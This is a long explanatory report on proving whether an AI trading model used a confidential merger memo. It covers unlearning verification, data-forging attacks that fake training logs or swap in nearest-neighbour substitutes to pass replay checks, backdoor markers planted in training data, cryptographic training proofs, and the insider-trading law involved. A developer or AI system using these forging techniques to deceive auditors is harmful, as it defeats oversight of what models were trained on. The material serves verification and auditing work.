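This check correctly accepted genuine unlearning 98.9 per cent of the time for whole categories and 94.9 per cent of the time for individual pictures. It rejected more than 99 per cent of the fakes. It also usually rejected models that had changed for other reasons. When the researchers trained models further on the pictures they were meant to unlearn, the check rejected 96.8 per cent of them in the category tests and 92.9 per cent in the individual-picture tests.

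A bigger weakness is that the check often accepts partial removal. When the researchers left three quarters of the pictures whose removal was requested out of retraining, the check accepted 84 per cent of the claims about categories and 65 per cent of those about individual pictures, so a provider that kept a quarter of the forbidden data would usually have passed. The check rarely accepted the result when they left out only a quarter of the pictures.

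The verifier also needs the original model, the new model and an environment that accurately reports their internal activity. Zhou and colleagues assume that the provider has not tampered with this environment. They tested only image classifiers, and their requests to remove individual pictures usually covered a tenth of the training set. These results don't show whether the check would detect the removal of one memo from a language model.

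### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a verifier cannot, in general, prove from a model's weights that the memo played no part in producing them, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

Each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, so different batches can change the weights identically. In the earlier model, a single weight predicts the mean of the data. At a weight of 10, a batch containing 2 and 8 has an average gradient of 10 − 5 = 5. A batch containing 4 and 6 has the same average gradient and changes the weight by the same amount. If 8 is the forbidden number, the developer can train on 2 and 8 but log that it used 4 and 6. A verifier who repeats the step with 4 and 6 will get the recorded weight.

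*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) calls two datasets forgeable if training on either could produce the same weights, apart from a small error at each step. A developer who has a substitute dataset without a particular record could therefore claim to have unlearned that record without changing the model.

Thudi and colleagues tried this forgery on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. To replace a training step that had used the unwanted image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were only about 10⁻⁶ away from the recorded ones. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, forgery becomes easier as batches grow. They concluded that neither the final weights nor the sequence of weights during training is enough to prove that data has been removed,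 and that a developer can prove only that it followed a particular procedure.

The argument limits how well anyone can prove that data was absent, but it matters less for proving that data was present. If the firm's model outputs the memo's exact price and several of its unusual phrases, the firm would have to name other documents that could have taught the model all of them, which it probably could not do.

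### How hard forgery is in practice

When a verifier repeats a training step, the result often differs slightly from the recorded one because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. The verifier must therefore usually allow a small error, and a forger needs a substitute batch whose error is within that limit.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the errors from honest repetition and from forgery. At ordinary precision, honest repetition on the same kind of processor gave errors of at most about 10⁻⁶. When the researchers replaced every example in a batch, the known forging methods gave errors at least 10,000 times as large. A verifier who had measured the honest errors first would have caught all these forgeries.

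Forgery was easier with bfloat16, a less precise number format that developers often use to train large models. When the researchers replaced one example in a batch of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than it would be without forgery. The firm's situation is similar, since the memo is one document among many. But errors were larger when the model predicted the example badly, as it usually does early in training. The firm would have to disguise every step that used the memo, including the first, when the model could not yet have predicted the secret price. The largest model tested had only 5.7 million weights, so the experiments do not show how forgery would work on a modern language model.

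A stricter verifier could allow no error. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues argued for this in 2023 and proved that existing forging methods cannot produce an exact match. This check requires the original software, hardware and random seed. Under those conditions, and with automatic speed adjustments turned off, Suliman and colleagues got zero error from honest repetition. On a different processor, the error rose to about 10⁻⁶, so a verifier who used the wrong machine could accuse an honest firm of forgery.

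Even exact matching does not stop someone from cheating while actually retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues removed the unwanted images but replaced each with the most similar remaining image of the same category. Every step in the log was genuine, so it passed a replay with zero error. If the firm did the same with the memo, the memo would be gone from the training data but would still have determined which lawful documents replaced it, so the new model could carry causal taint.

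How much the model kept is another matter. These are the scores (out of 100) on deleted images from CIFAR-10, another set of labelled photographs:

| Model | Score on deleted images | Passes an exact replay |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | no |
| Honest retraining | 83.6 | yes |
| Retraining on chosen substitutes | 82.4 to 83.8 | yes |
| Forged log | 100.0 | no |

Retraining on chosen substitutes passed the strict check, but the model kept almost none of the information that honest retraining would have removed. Forging the log let the model keep all of it, but the log passed only if the verifier allowed errors of about 10⁻³, far larger than those usually produced by honestly repeating the training. The paper's title is therefore too pessimistic about verifiers who can replay training exactly.

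A verifier can also stop the firm from choosing its substitutes, for example by ordering the documents with a random number the firm does not control. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof of unlearning that includes defences against both random search for matching batches and replacement with the nearest neighbour.

### Markers that the data owner plants

The bank could have prepared for this dispute by putting a random six-digit reference number in the memo. A model that had never trained on the memo would guess the number about once in a million attempts. If the firm's model gives the right number on its first attempt, the bank has very strong evidence that the model trained on the memo. If each recipient's copy had a different number, the bank would also learn whose copy the firm had used.

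Researchers have mostly tested markers on images. To create a marker called a backdoor, the owner adds a small pattern of pixels to some pictures and gives them a wrong label, so that a model trained on them gives this label whenever the pattern appears. The owner later asks the provider to remove the pictures and checks whether the pattern still works. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, the untouched original model had a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of passing this check as unlearned, but the model retrained on chosen substitutes passed 99.7 per cent of the time.

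A marker can also disappear before the data it is supposed to represent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SMS* that approximate unlearning removes backdoors much faster than it removes genuine records. The firm's model might lose the reference number and keep the price. Their method instead hides a personal code inside the genuine records, without changing the labels, and trains the model to represent the code together with the rest of the record. The provider has to use a special training procedure, and Wang and colleagues assume that it trains honestly and may cheat only when asked to remove data. A firm that secretly trained on a stolen memo would not meet that assumption.

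A dishonest provider could also train the model to give harmless answers on the records named in a removal request. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) tries to prevent this by planting related samples. The owner asks the provider to remove some samples but tests the model on a different one, whose answer depends on whether the others were in the training data. The provider cannot tell from the request which answer it needs to fake.

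The owner must plant these markers before the data leaves its control, so they can't be used for a memo that is already in the firm's folder. The firm could also delete an obvious reference number before training. A missing marker is therefore much weaker evidence than one the model reproduces.

### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography could let the firm prove what it did without giving the bank its weights or other documents. The firm would first publish a commitment, which is a short string calculated from the weights or data. It could not later claim that the string came from different weights or data. The firm would then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a verifier check that a calculation on the committed weights or data is correct but reveals nothing else about them.

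The most complete version proves every step of training, but it is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes per training step for a small image network. At that speed, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a newer system that takes less than a second per step, but for a model with 10 million weights, hundreds of times smaller than a modest language model.

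Liang and colleagues prove less, which lets their method handle much larger models. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor could check each proof in less than half a second.

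This could make membership inference more reliable, though it does not prove what the model trained on. The bank would learn the committed model's true score on the memo, and the firm could not use a filter to replace the answer. The bank would still have only one record to test, so the result would remain uncertain. It would also have to send the memo's text to the firm, because this method lets both sides see the test data.

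The firm must commit to a model before it sees the test data, because otherwise it can prepare a model that passes. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined earlier certification schemes and found that most either did not state when the developer sees the audit data or assumed that the developer's model or training data could be trusted. Even the schemes that resist this attack prove something only about the data the auditor chose.

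Liu and Sharma instead keep a signed log of training and replay a random selection of steps. At each step, the software records short fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the update. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A verifier with access to the model and training data can ask whether a given sample was used in training, and also whether it was left out, which is what the bank wants to know.

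Random replay is better at catching widespread cheating than a single false entry. If a verifier replays a fraction r of the steps, the probability of missing k false steps is:

(1 − r)^k

Suppose the verifier replays 1 per cent of the steps. A firm that hid forbidden data in 500 steps would have a less than 1 per cent chance of escaping detection. But if it trained on one memo three times and falsified those three steps, its chance would be 97 per cent, unless the fingerprints exposed it. In a short fine-tuning run, the verifier can replay every step to avoid this problem.

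The fast version of Liu and Sharma's system also depends on disguised software on the developer's computers, which they assume the developer cannot alter or imitate. A slower version replaces this assumption with a cryptographic proof. In either version, the memo's fingerprint would not match the analyst's email summarising it, so the verifier would need to look for the email separately.

### What the firm could prove now

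The firm's best option is to prove how it made its new model. An independent verifier would remove the memo and everything derived from it from the folder, then use the firm's records to repeat the fine-tuning on the original type of machine. An exact match between the result and the firm's new model would provide that proof. The verifier must then check that the firm trades with the same model, for example by comparing a fingerprint of its weights with one taken from the trading system.

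This works only if the supplier did not train the base model on the memo. Otherwise, repeating the fine-tuning would reproduce the problem, so the verifier would have to check the supplier's training as well. For a large set of deleted records, such as the 1,000 client emails, a membership test could still give a useful estimate of how many remain.

The firm may instead want to prove that the memo has no influence on its current model's advice. Once a verifier has confirmed the twin, the firm can give both models the same inputs and compare their probabilities of recommending each share. If the probabilities differ by less than an agreed amount on all of 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that larger differences occur on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 inputs chosen the same way. But if only 1 in 5,000 inputs concerns company A, the verifier could easily miss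 the inputs that matter most, so the test should include many about A, its competitors and other likely takeover targets.

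## Applying the possession and use standards to a model

A firm that has lost its training folder or settings can't build the twin, so it can't compare the two models' advice. Someone who favours a possession standard could then argue:

1. The model holds the information in the memo.
2. Nobody can show whether a particular recommendation used it.
3. Where nobody can show use, possession should decide.
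4. Every trade in company A that the model recommends while the merger is secret is therefore unlawful.

Gesmer gives some support to the claim about proof, noting that models do not record which data points influenced which outputs. Judges who accepted the argument would also need little technical evidence beyond the training log.

### Testing the premises

The log shows that the firm trained its model on the memo, but not that the model retained the information. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, retained very little of some books in its training data. The firm's model probably retained something, because the memo was in a small folder used at the end of training. But that may be only a slight preference for A, from which nobody could learn that a merger is coming. A court would have to decide whether that counts as possessing the memo. If it does, someone must show that the preference came from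 the memo and not from public news, which requires the same comparison as a use standard.

It is sometimes possible to show that a model used a forbidden memo. If the memo entered during a short fine-tuning run, a firm that kept its records can repeat the run without it, and the best attribution methods predict the result of such retraining well. Use is harder to show when the document entered during months of pre-training or the firm kept no records.

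The third premise is about who should lose when evidence is missing. Normally the side that has to prove something loses if it can't. The firm chose the documents and controls the weights and logs, which is a good reason to reverse this rule and make the firm prove that the model didn't use the information. It isn't a reason to ignore that proof if the firm has it. A strict possession standard would also give firms no reason to keep training records, since the records could never help them. In a criminal case, under *Smith*, prosecutors could not rely even on a presumption of use.

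The conclusion is too broad because it covers a purchase of A on a day when newspapers are full of takeover reports and the twin gives the same advice. It is also too narrow because it misses a case where the memo caused the purchase of another chemical company.

### Trades that the memo argued against

Suppose A's largest factory burns down and the model recommends selling A's shares. According to the memo, a buyer will pay well above the current price, which is a reason to keep the shares. The firm's model recommends the sale with probability 0.70 and the twin recommends it with probability 0.75, so the memo made the sale slightly less likely. Under a possession standard the sale is still unlawful, as it would be for the employee who sold her shares to buy a house.

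The problem grows with the number of companies the archive covers. If it holds secrets about 300 companies, the firm could not use its model to trade in any one of them until the secrets about that company became public or lost their importance.

A supporter of the possession standard could answer that firms can avoid these problems by checking documents before training. That answer is fair if the firm never checked, but less convincing if it checked carefully and missed one mislabelled file, especially if it can show that the file made no difference.

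### Presuming use and letting the firm rebut it

A court could instead presume that the model used the memo and let the firm prove otherwise, much as the Eleventh Circuit did for human insiders in *Adler*. For a model, whether that presumption is justified depends on how the firm trained it. If the firm fine-tuned its model on a small folder that included the memo, the memo is reasonably likely to have affected the model's advice about A. If the memo was one document among trillions of tokens, the presumption would usually be false. A sensible rule would therefore require the SEC to show first that the firm trained the model on the memo in a way likely to affect its advice, and that the memo made the trade look profitable.

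The best rebuttal would be a twin that the firm had built before the trade, that an independent verifier had confirmed by repeating the training, and that gave similar advice on that day's logged inputs. The court would still have to decide how similar the advice must be. With p for the firm's model and q for the twin, as before, the share of the model's recommendations that the memo accounts for is:

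(p − q) / p

This assumes that the memo never turns a recommendation to buy into some other advice. If p is 0.60, the share is 92 per cent when q is 0.05 and about 3 per cent when q is 0.58. Under the civil standard of proof, the memo was more likely than not the deciding cause if the share is above one half, which means that p is more than twice q. American courts have used this arithmetic in drug cases. In the *Daubert* litigation in 1995, the Ninth Circuit required evidence that a morning sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

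On that test, the firm would win if q were 0.30 or more. It could still lose under the Rajaratnam instruction, which counted any factor "however small". It could also lose if the twin would have bought fewer shares or bought later.

Without a twin, the firm would need other evidence that it would have bought A anyway. An analyst might have made a written case for A before the memo arrived, or a model whose training ended before then might make the same recommendation. Michael and colleagues suggest that "explainable AI" techniques, which help people understand a model's decisions, could help show that restricted information did not inform a trade. They add that this may not be enough where knowingly possessing the information creates liability. The model's own written explanations would be weak evidence even under a use standard.

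### Who is aware when nobody read the memo

The test in Rule 10b5-1 is whether "the person making the purchase or sale" was aware of the information. US securities law defines a person as a human being, a company or a government body, so the person here is the firm, not its model. It would be odd to say a firm is aware of a merger because a memo about it has sat unread in a filing cabinet for years. Training a model on the memo does more than store it, but no one at the firm learns about the merger that way.

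The SEC would therefore look for employees whose knowledge the law treats as the firm's. According to Michael and colleagues, a firm does not automatically know everything its employees know. But a court may sometimes attribute to it what employees learn on the job, particularly those who load data, develop models, approve them for compliance, manage portfolios or monitor trades. Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to ask whether people designed systems that "foreseeably allow MNPI to influence trading or recommendations", so nobody would have to prove what a machine intended. Deliberately avoiding the facts can also create risk for the firm.

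In the memo example, the knowledge may be divided among employees. Suppose an engineer knew that the folder contained a merger memo but did not know that the firm would buy A, while the portfolio manager knew about the purchase but not the memo. Neither intended to trade on a secret, and many US courts are reluctant to find fraudulent intent by adding together what different employees knew. The SEC's case would be much stronger if the engineer had known that the model would choose shares and had put the memo in to improve its choices.

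If the SEC shows that the firm was aware of the information, the firm may turn to the defence for organisations. For this defence, the Code of Federal Regulations requires "the individual making the investment decision" to have been unaware of it. The portfolio manager was unaware, so the condition, read literally, is met even if the memo determined the trade, because the SEC wrote the rule with secrets that pass between people in mind.

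The firm must also show that it had reasonable policies, "taking into consideration the nature of the person's business". If its business includes training models on its own archive, an information barrier that restricts only people is hardly reasonable. A firm that searched the folder for deal documents and missed one would have a much better claim to the defence.

If the model sends orders to the exchange without anyone's approval, no individual decides to buy A. A court could treat the employee who deployed the model as the decision-maker, or it could hold that the firm can't use the defence at all. The second approach would encourage firms to have someone who knows nothing approve every order. It makes more sense to look to the person who chose the model and set its limits, since that person could have asked about its training data.

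The equivalent European defence would be harder to claim. The Market Abuse Regulation also requires that the firm did not recommend the trade to the employee who made it or otherwise influence them. A recommendation from the firm's own model could well count as a recommendation by the firm.

### Virtu and the duty to have controls

The SEC can avoid many of these questions by bringing a case about the firm's controls. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers to have policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of MNPI, and the Investment Advisers Act places a similar duty on advisers. Michael and colleagues think these rules may pose a more direct risk to firms using AI than an insider trading claim does.

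In the Virtu settlement, for example, the SEC alleged that from at least January 2018 to April 2019 the group's broker, Virtu Americas, lacked adequate policies to keep its own traders away from institutional customers' order data (*Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC*, 2025). The data included each customer's name, the security, whether the customer was buying or selling, the price and the volume, and were stored in both a main database and a backup. Gesmer adds that employees had broad access through a shared login.

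When the SEC sued in September 2023, Virtu Financial, the parent company, objected that the complaint did not allege any actual improper access or use. The case still ended on 2 December 2025 with a court order against future violations of section 15(g) and a civil penalty of $2.5 million. Virtu Americas neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims against the broker and all its claims against the parent.

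Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) concludes that weak controls can lead to enforcement without evidence of misuse. In the memo example, the SEC could ask who checked the folder, who approved the training and which staff could use the model, without needing to know p or q. The model is comparable to the backup database, because a firm that locks the memo's folder but lets traders use a model trained on its contents has protected only one of two places where the information may be.

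However, Virtu's settlement does not bind other courts, and the case did not concern a model. Michael and colleagues point out that the standard requires reasonable rather than perfect controls, and that the industry has not yet agreed on what reasonable AI controls are. Gesmer expects early AI cases to resemble Virtu's, with poor records of training data or a gap between a firm's public claims and its practice. No court has tested the bolder theory that training on MNPI is itself misuse.

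### A model frozen before the information existed

Suppose the firm fixes its model's weights in January. The bankers first discuss the merger in March, the head of trading hears about it in April, and the model recommends buying A in May. The weights can't contain information about the merger, so if the inputs don't either, the model has not used any. But the head of trading is aware of the merger, so approving the purchase could make the firm liable under a possession standard.

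The defence for advance plans seems to fit, because such a plan may rely on a computer program, but the firm must not deviate from the plan. If the head of trading can reject some recommendations and accept others, April's secret can influence which trades go ahead.

The 30-day wait before the first trade is also awkward for a trading firm, because it restarts whenever the firm changes the planned trades. If the firm retrains its model every Friday and each new version would trade differently, the 30 days might never pass. The rule also generally allows only one such plan at a time for the same company's shares, which would be a problem for a firm with several models that can all trade A.

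An easier solution is to let the model run without the head of trading, supervised by someone who knows nothing of the merger. The firm could then rely on the defence for organisations. It would also need to keep inside information out of the model's inputs, since a model with frozen weights can still act on any that a search tool retrieves.

### A memo that is public or out of date

Once the companies announce the merger, anyone may trade on it, but not necessarily in the first few seconds. In *Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), the Second Circuit found a director liable for ordering shares soon after his company told reporters about an ore discovery, because the news had not yet reached the main financial wire. A model that learned the merger's terms months earlier could have a similar head start over investors still reading the announcement.

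The announcement may also reveal only part of the memo. Suppose the memo says that if the purchase of A fails, the buyer will bid for company C. The announcement makes the price for A public but leaves the plan for C secret. The firm therefore has to check which facts are still confidential, and can't clear the whole memo on the day of the announcement.

Other secrets become less important without ever becoming public. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the importance of a possible merger depends on both its probability and its size. If the merger would raise A's share price by 40 per cent and has a 60 per cent chance of happening, the expected gain is:

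0.60 × 40 = 24 per cent

If the talks collapse and only a 2 per cent chance of a deal remains, the expected gain falls to 0.8 per cent. The Court set no numerical threshold, but a judge would find it much harder to conclude that the old memo is material.

However, the model may still favour A as strongly as before. Gesmer warns that a model can retain and generalise patterns from MNPI after the information has gone stale. If the information is no longer material, this isn't insider trading, however large p − q is. Michael and colleagues note that a confidentiality agreement may forbid using deal information for any financial benefit, so the firm could still be in breach of contract.

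### A vendor's model with unknown training data

Now suppose a software vendor trained the model on one client's merger memo, and the investment firm rents the model without any of its employees knowing this. When the firm buys A, it has a model whose weights may contain the secret. An insider trading claim would probably fail unless the firm had deliberately avoided asking what the model was trained on.

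Because the vendor has not traded, the SEC would have to treat it as the source of a tip. A court might doubt that the vendor has passed on a secret when its model outputs only "buy A", although a human adviser can pass on the benefit of a secret in the same way. The vendor must also have understood that it was breaking a confidence and gained a personal benefit, which might be the subscription fee. European law covers the buyer more directly, because a person who follows a recommendation commits insider dealing if they know, or ought to know, that it is based on inside information.

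The buyer's position changes if the bank writes to say, without naming any companies, that the vendor trained the model on the bank's confidential deals. The buyer now knows that the model may contain secrets, but not what they are. If it keeps trading because the model's advice is unusually profitable, a court would have good reason to call that deliberate avoidance or recklessness, even though the buyer arguably still isn't aware of "the information". Its position is much the same as that of an investor who follows a friend's tips after learning that the friend has a source at a bank.

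Gesmer compares vendors' models with alternative data, such as satellite images or card spending records. Firms that buy such data already have to check how their suppliers obtained it. A model's buyer can ask for a list of sources and a contractual promise that the vendor used no client secrets. The buyer usually can't retrain the model, so these promises and the right to audit them may be its main protection.

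### A trade in a different company

The memo may lead the model to recommend company B, which has no part in the merger. US law has one prominent case on shadow trading, the use of one company's secrets to trade in another. Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a drug company that Pfizer was about to buy. According to the SEC's *Matthew Panuwat*, the complaint alleged that he bought options on the shares of Incyte, a comparable drug company, within minutes of learning about the deal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023) puts his profit at $107,066.

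Carlton Fields' *SEC Cultivates Shadow Trading Theory* explains that the court had to assume the SEC's allegations were true when Panuwat asked it to dismiss the case, so the evidence was tested later. In one dispute, over awareness, the law firm Proskauer reports that Panuwat said there was no evidence he had read the email about the deal. The judge left that question for trial because the email had gone to Panuwat's office address and he had been "very involved" in parts of the sale.

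A jury found Panuwat liable on 5 April 2024. That September the judge refused a new trial and imposed a penalty of $321,197.40, three times his profit, but did not bar him from serving as a company director, according to Freshfields' *Judge Upholds Jury Verdict in SEC's First Shadow Trading Case*.

Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 11 June 2026. Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat* listed no decision by the end of July. According to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*, the court will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory if it upholds the verdict.

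Much of the appeal concerns Medivation's policy. It barred employees from using the company's secrets to trade in "another publicly traded company", and listed collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat says the list is complete and doesn't cover Incyte. The trial judge read it as examples. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that Judge VanDyke thought the policy clearly favoured Panuwat, while Judge Nguyen suggested that its drafters chose broad wording on purpose. The SEC also argued that Panuwat owed Medivation a duty simply because it had entrusted him with the information. Akin Gump thinks a new trial is the most Panuwat is likely to win.

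Whatever the Ninth Circuit decides, the investment firm should read its agreement with the bank. A promise not to trade in A may leave the firm free to buy B, while a promise not to profit from the memo in any way would cover both. The SEC would also have to show that the memo was material to B. That is plausible if B is A's closest competitor and investors expect it to be the next takeover target, but much less so if B is merely in the same industry.

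Proof would be harder than it was against Panuwat. He bought within minutes of the email, so the SEC could ask the jury to infer that he had used it. The model might recommend B months after training, without anyone at the firm having noticed a link between A and B. The firm could test for the memo's influence by giving the same inputs to the last version of the model from before it trained on the memo. If that version doesn't recommend B, the memo may be the cause, but so may anything else in the folder. The firm would need the twin to separate the memo's effect from that of the other documents.

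### AI analysis as an excuse for a trade

In the memo example, the portfolio manager has no inside information, but the model may have learned some. Axelrod and Engelmyer, in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, consider the reverse, in which someone with inside information asks an AI model about the company, receives a detailed case for buying its shares, and later says the analysis was the reason for the trade.

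An investment case produced with AI hardly helps a trader under a possession standard, because the trader knew the secret, but under a use standard it might create enough reasonable doubt to defeat a criminal charge. Axelrod and Engelmyer admit that a trader could have done much the same with web searches ten years ago, but think that AI makes a coherent case far easier to produce. A trader could also say that the AI combined many harmless pieces of information into a mosaic, although Axelrod and Engelmyer note that this defence failed for several well-known defendants, including Rajaratnam.

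A genuine AI analysis shows that there were public reasons to buy A, but not that the trader acted on them, because the trader may have asked about A only because of the secret. Investigators could test this by asking the same model the same question about 100 similar companies. If it recommends buying 70 of them, its advice doesn't explain why the trader chose A over the others. They could also check whether the trader usually follows the model's advice and whether the amount invested was normal.

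The timing of the explanation matters too. At Panuwat's trial, the SEC asked why he could now explain the Incyte purchase in detail when he had not done so in earlier testimony, according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Jury Finds Defendant Liable in SEC Shadow Trading Case*. The SEC would have found it harder to attack a saved, dated chat in this way. If the trader asked about A and decided to buy before learning the secret, the chat is good evidence under *Adler*, though it would not satisfy Rule 10b5-1 unless the trader had also made a binding arrangement to trade. If the trader asked an hour after reading the memo, and kept rewording the question until the answer was favourable, the chat would help the SEC.
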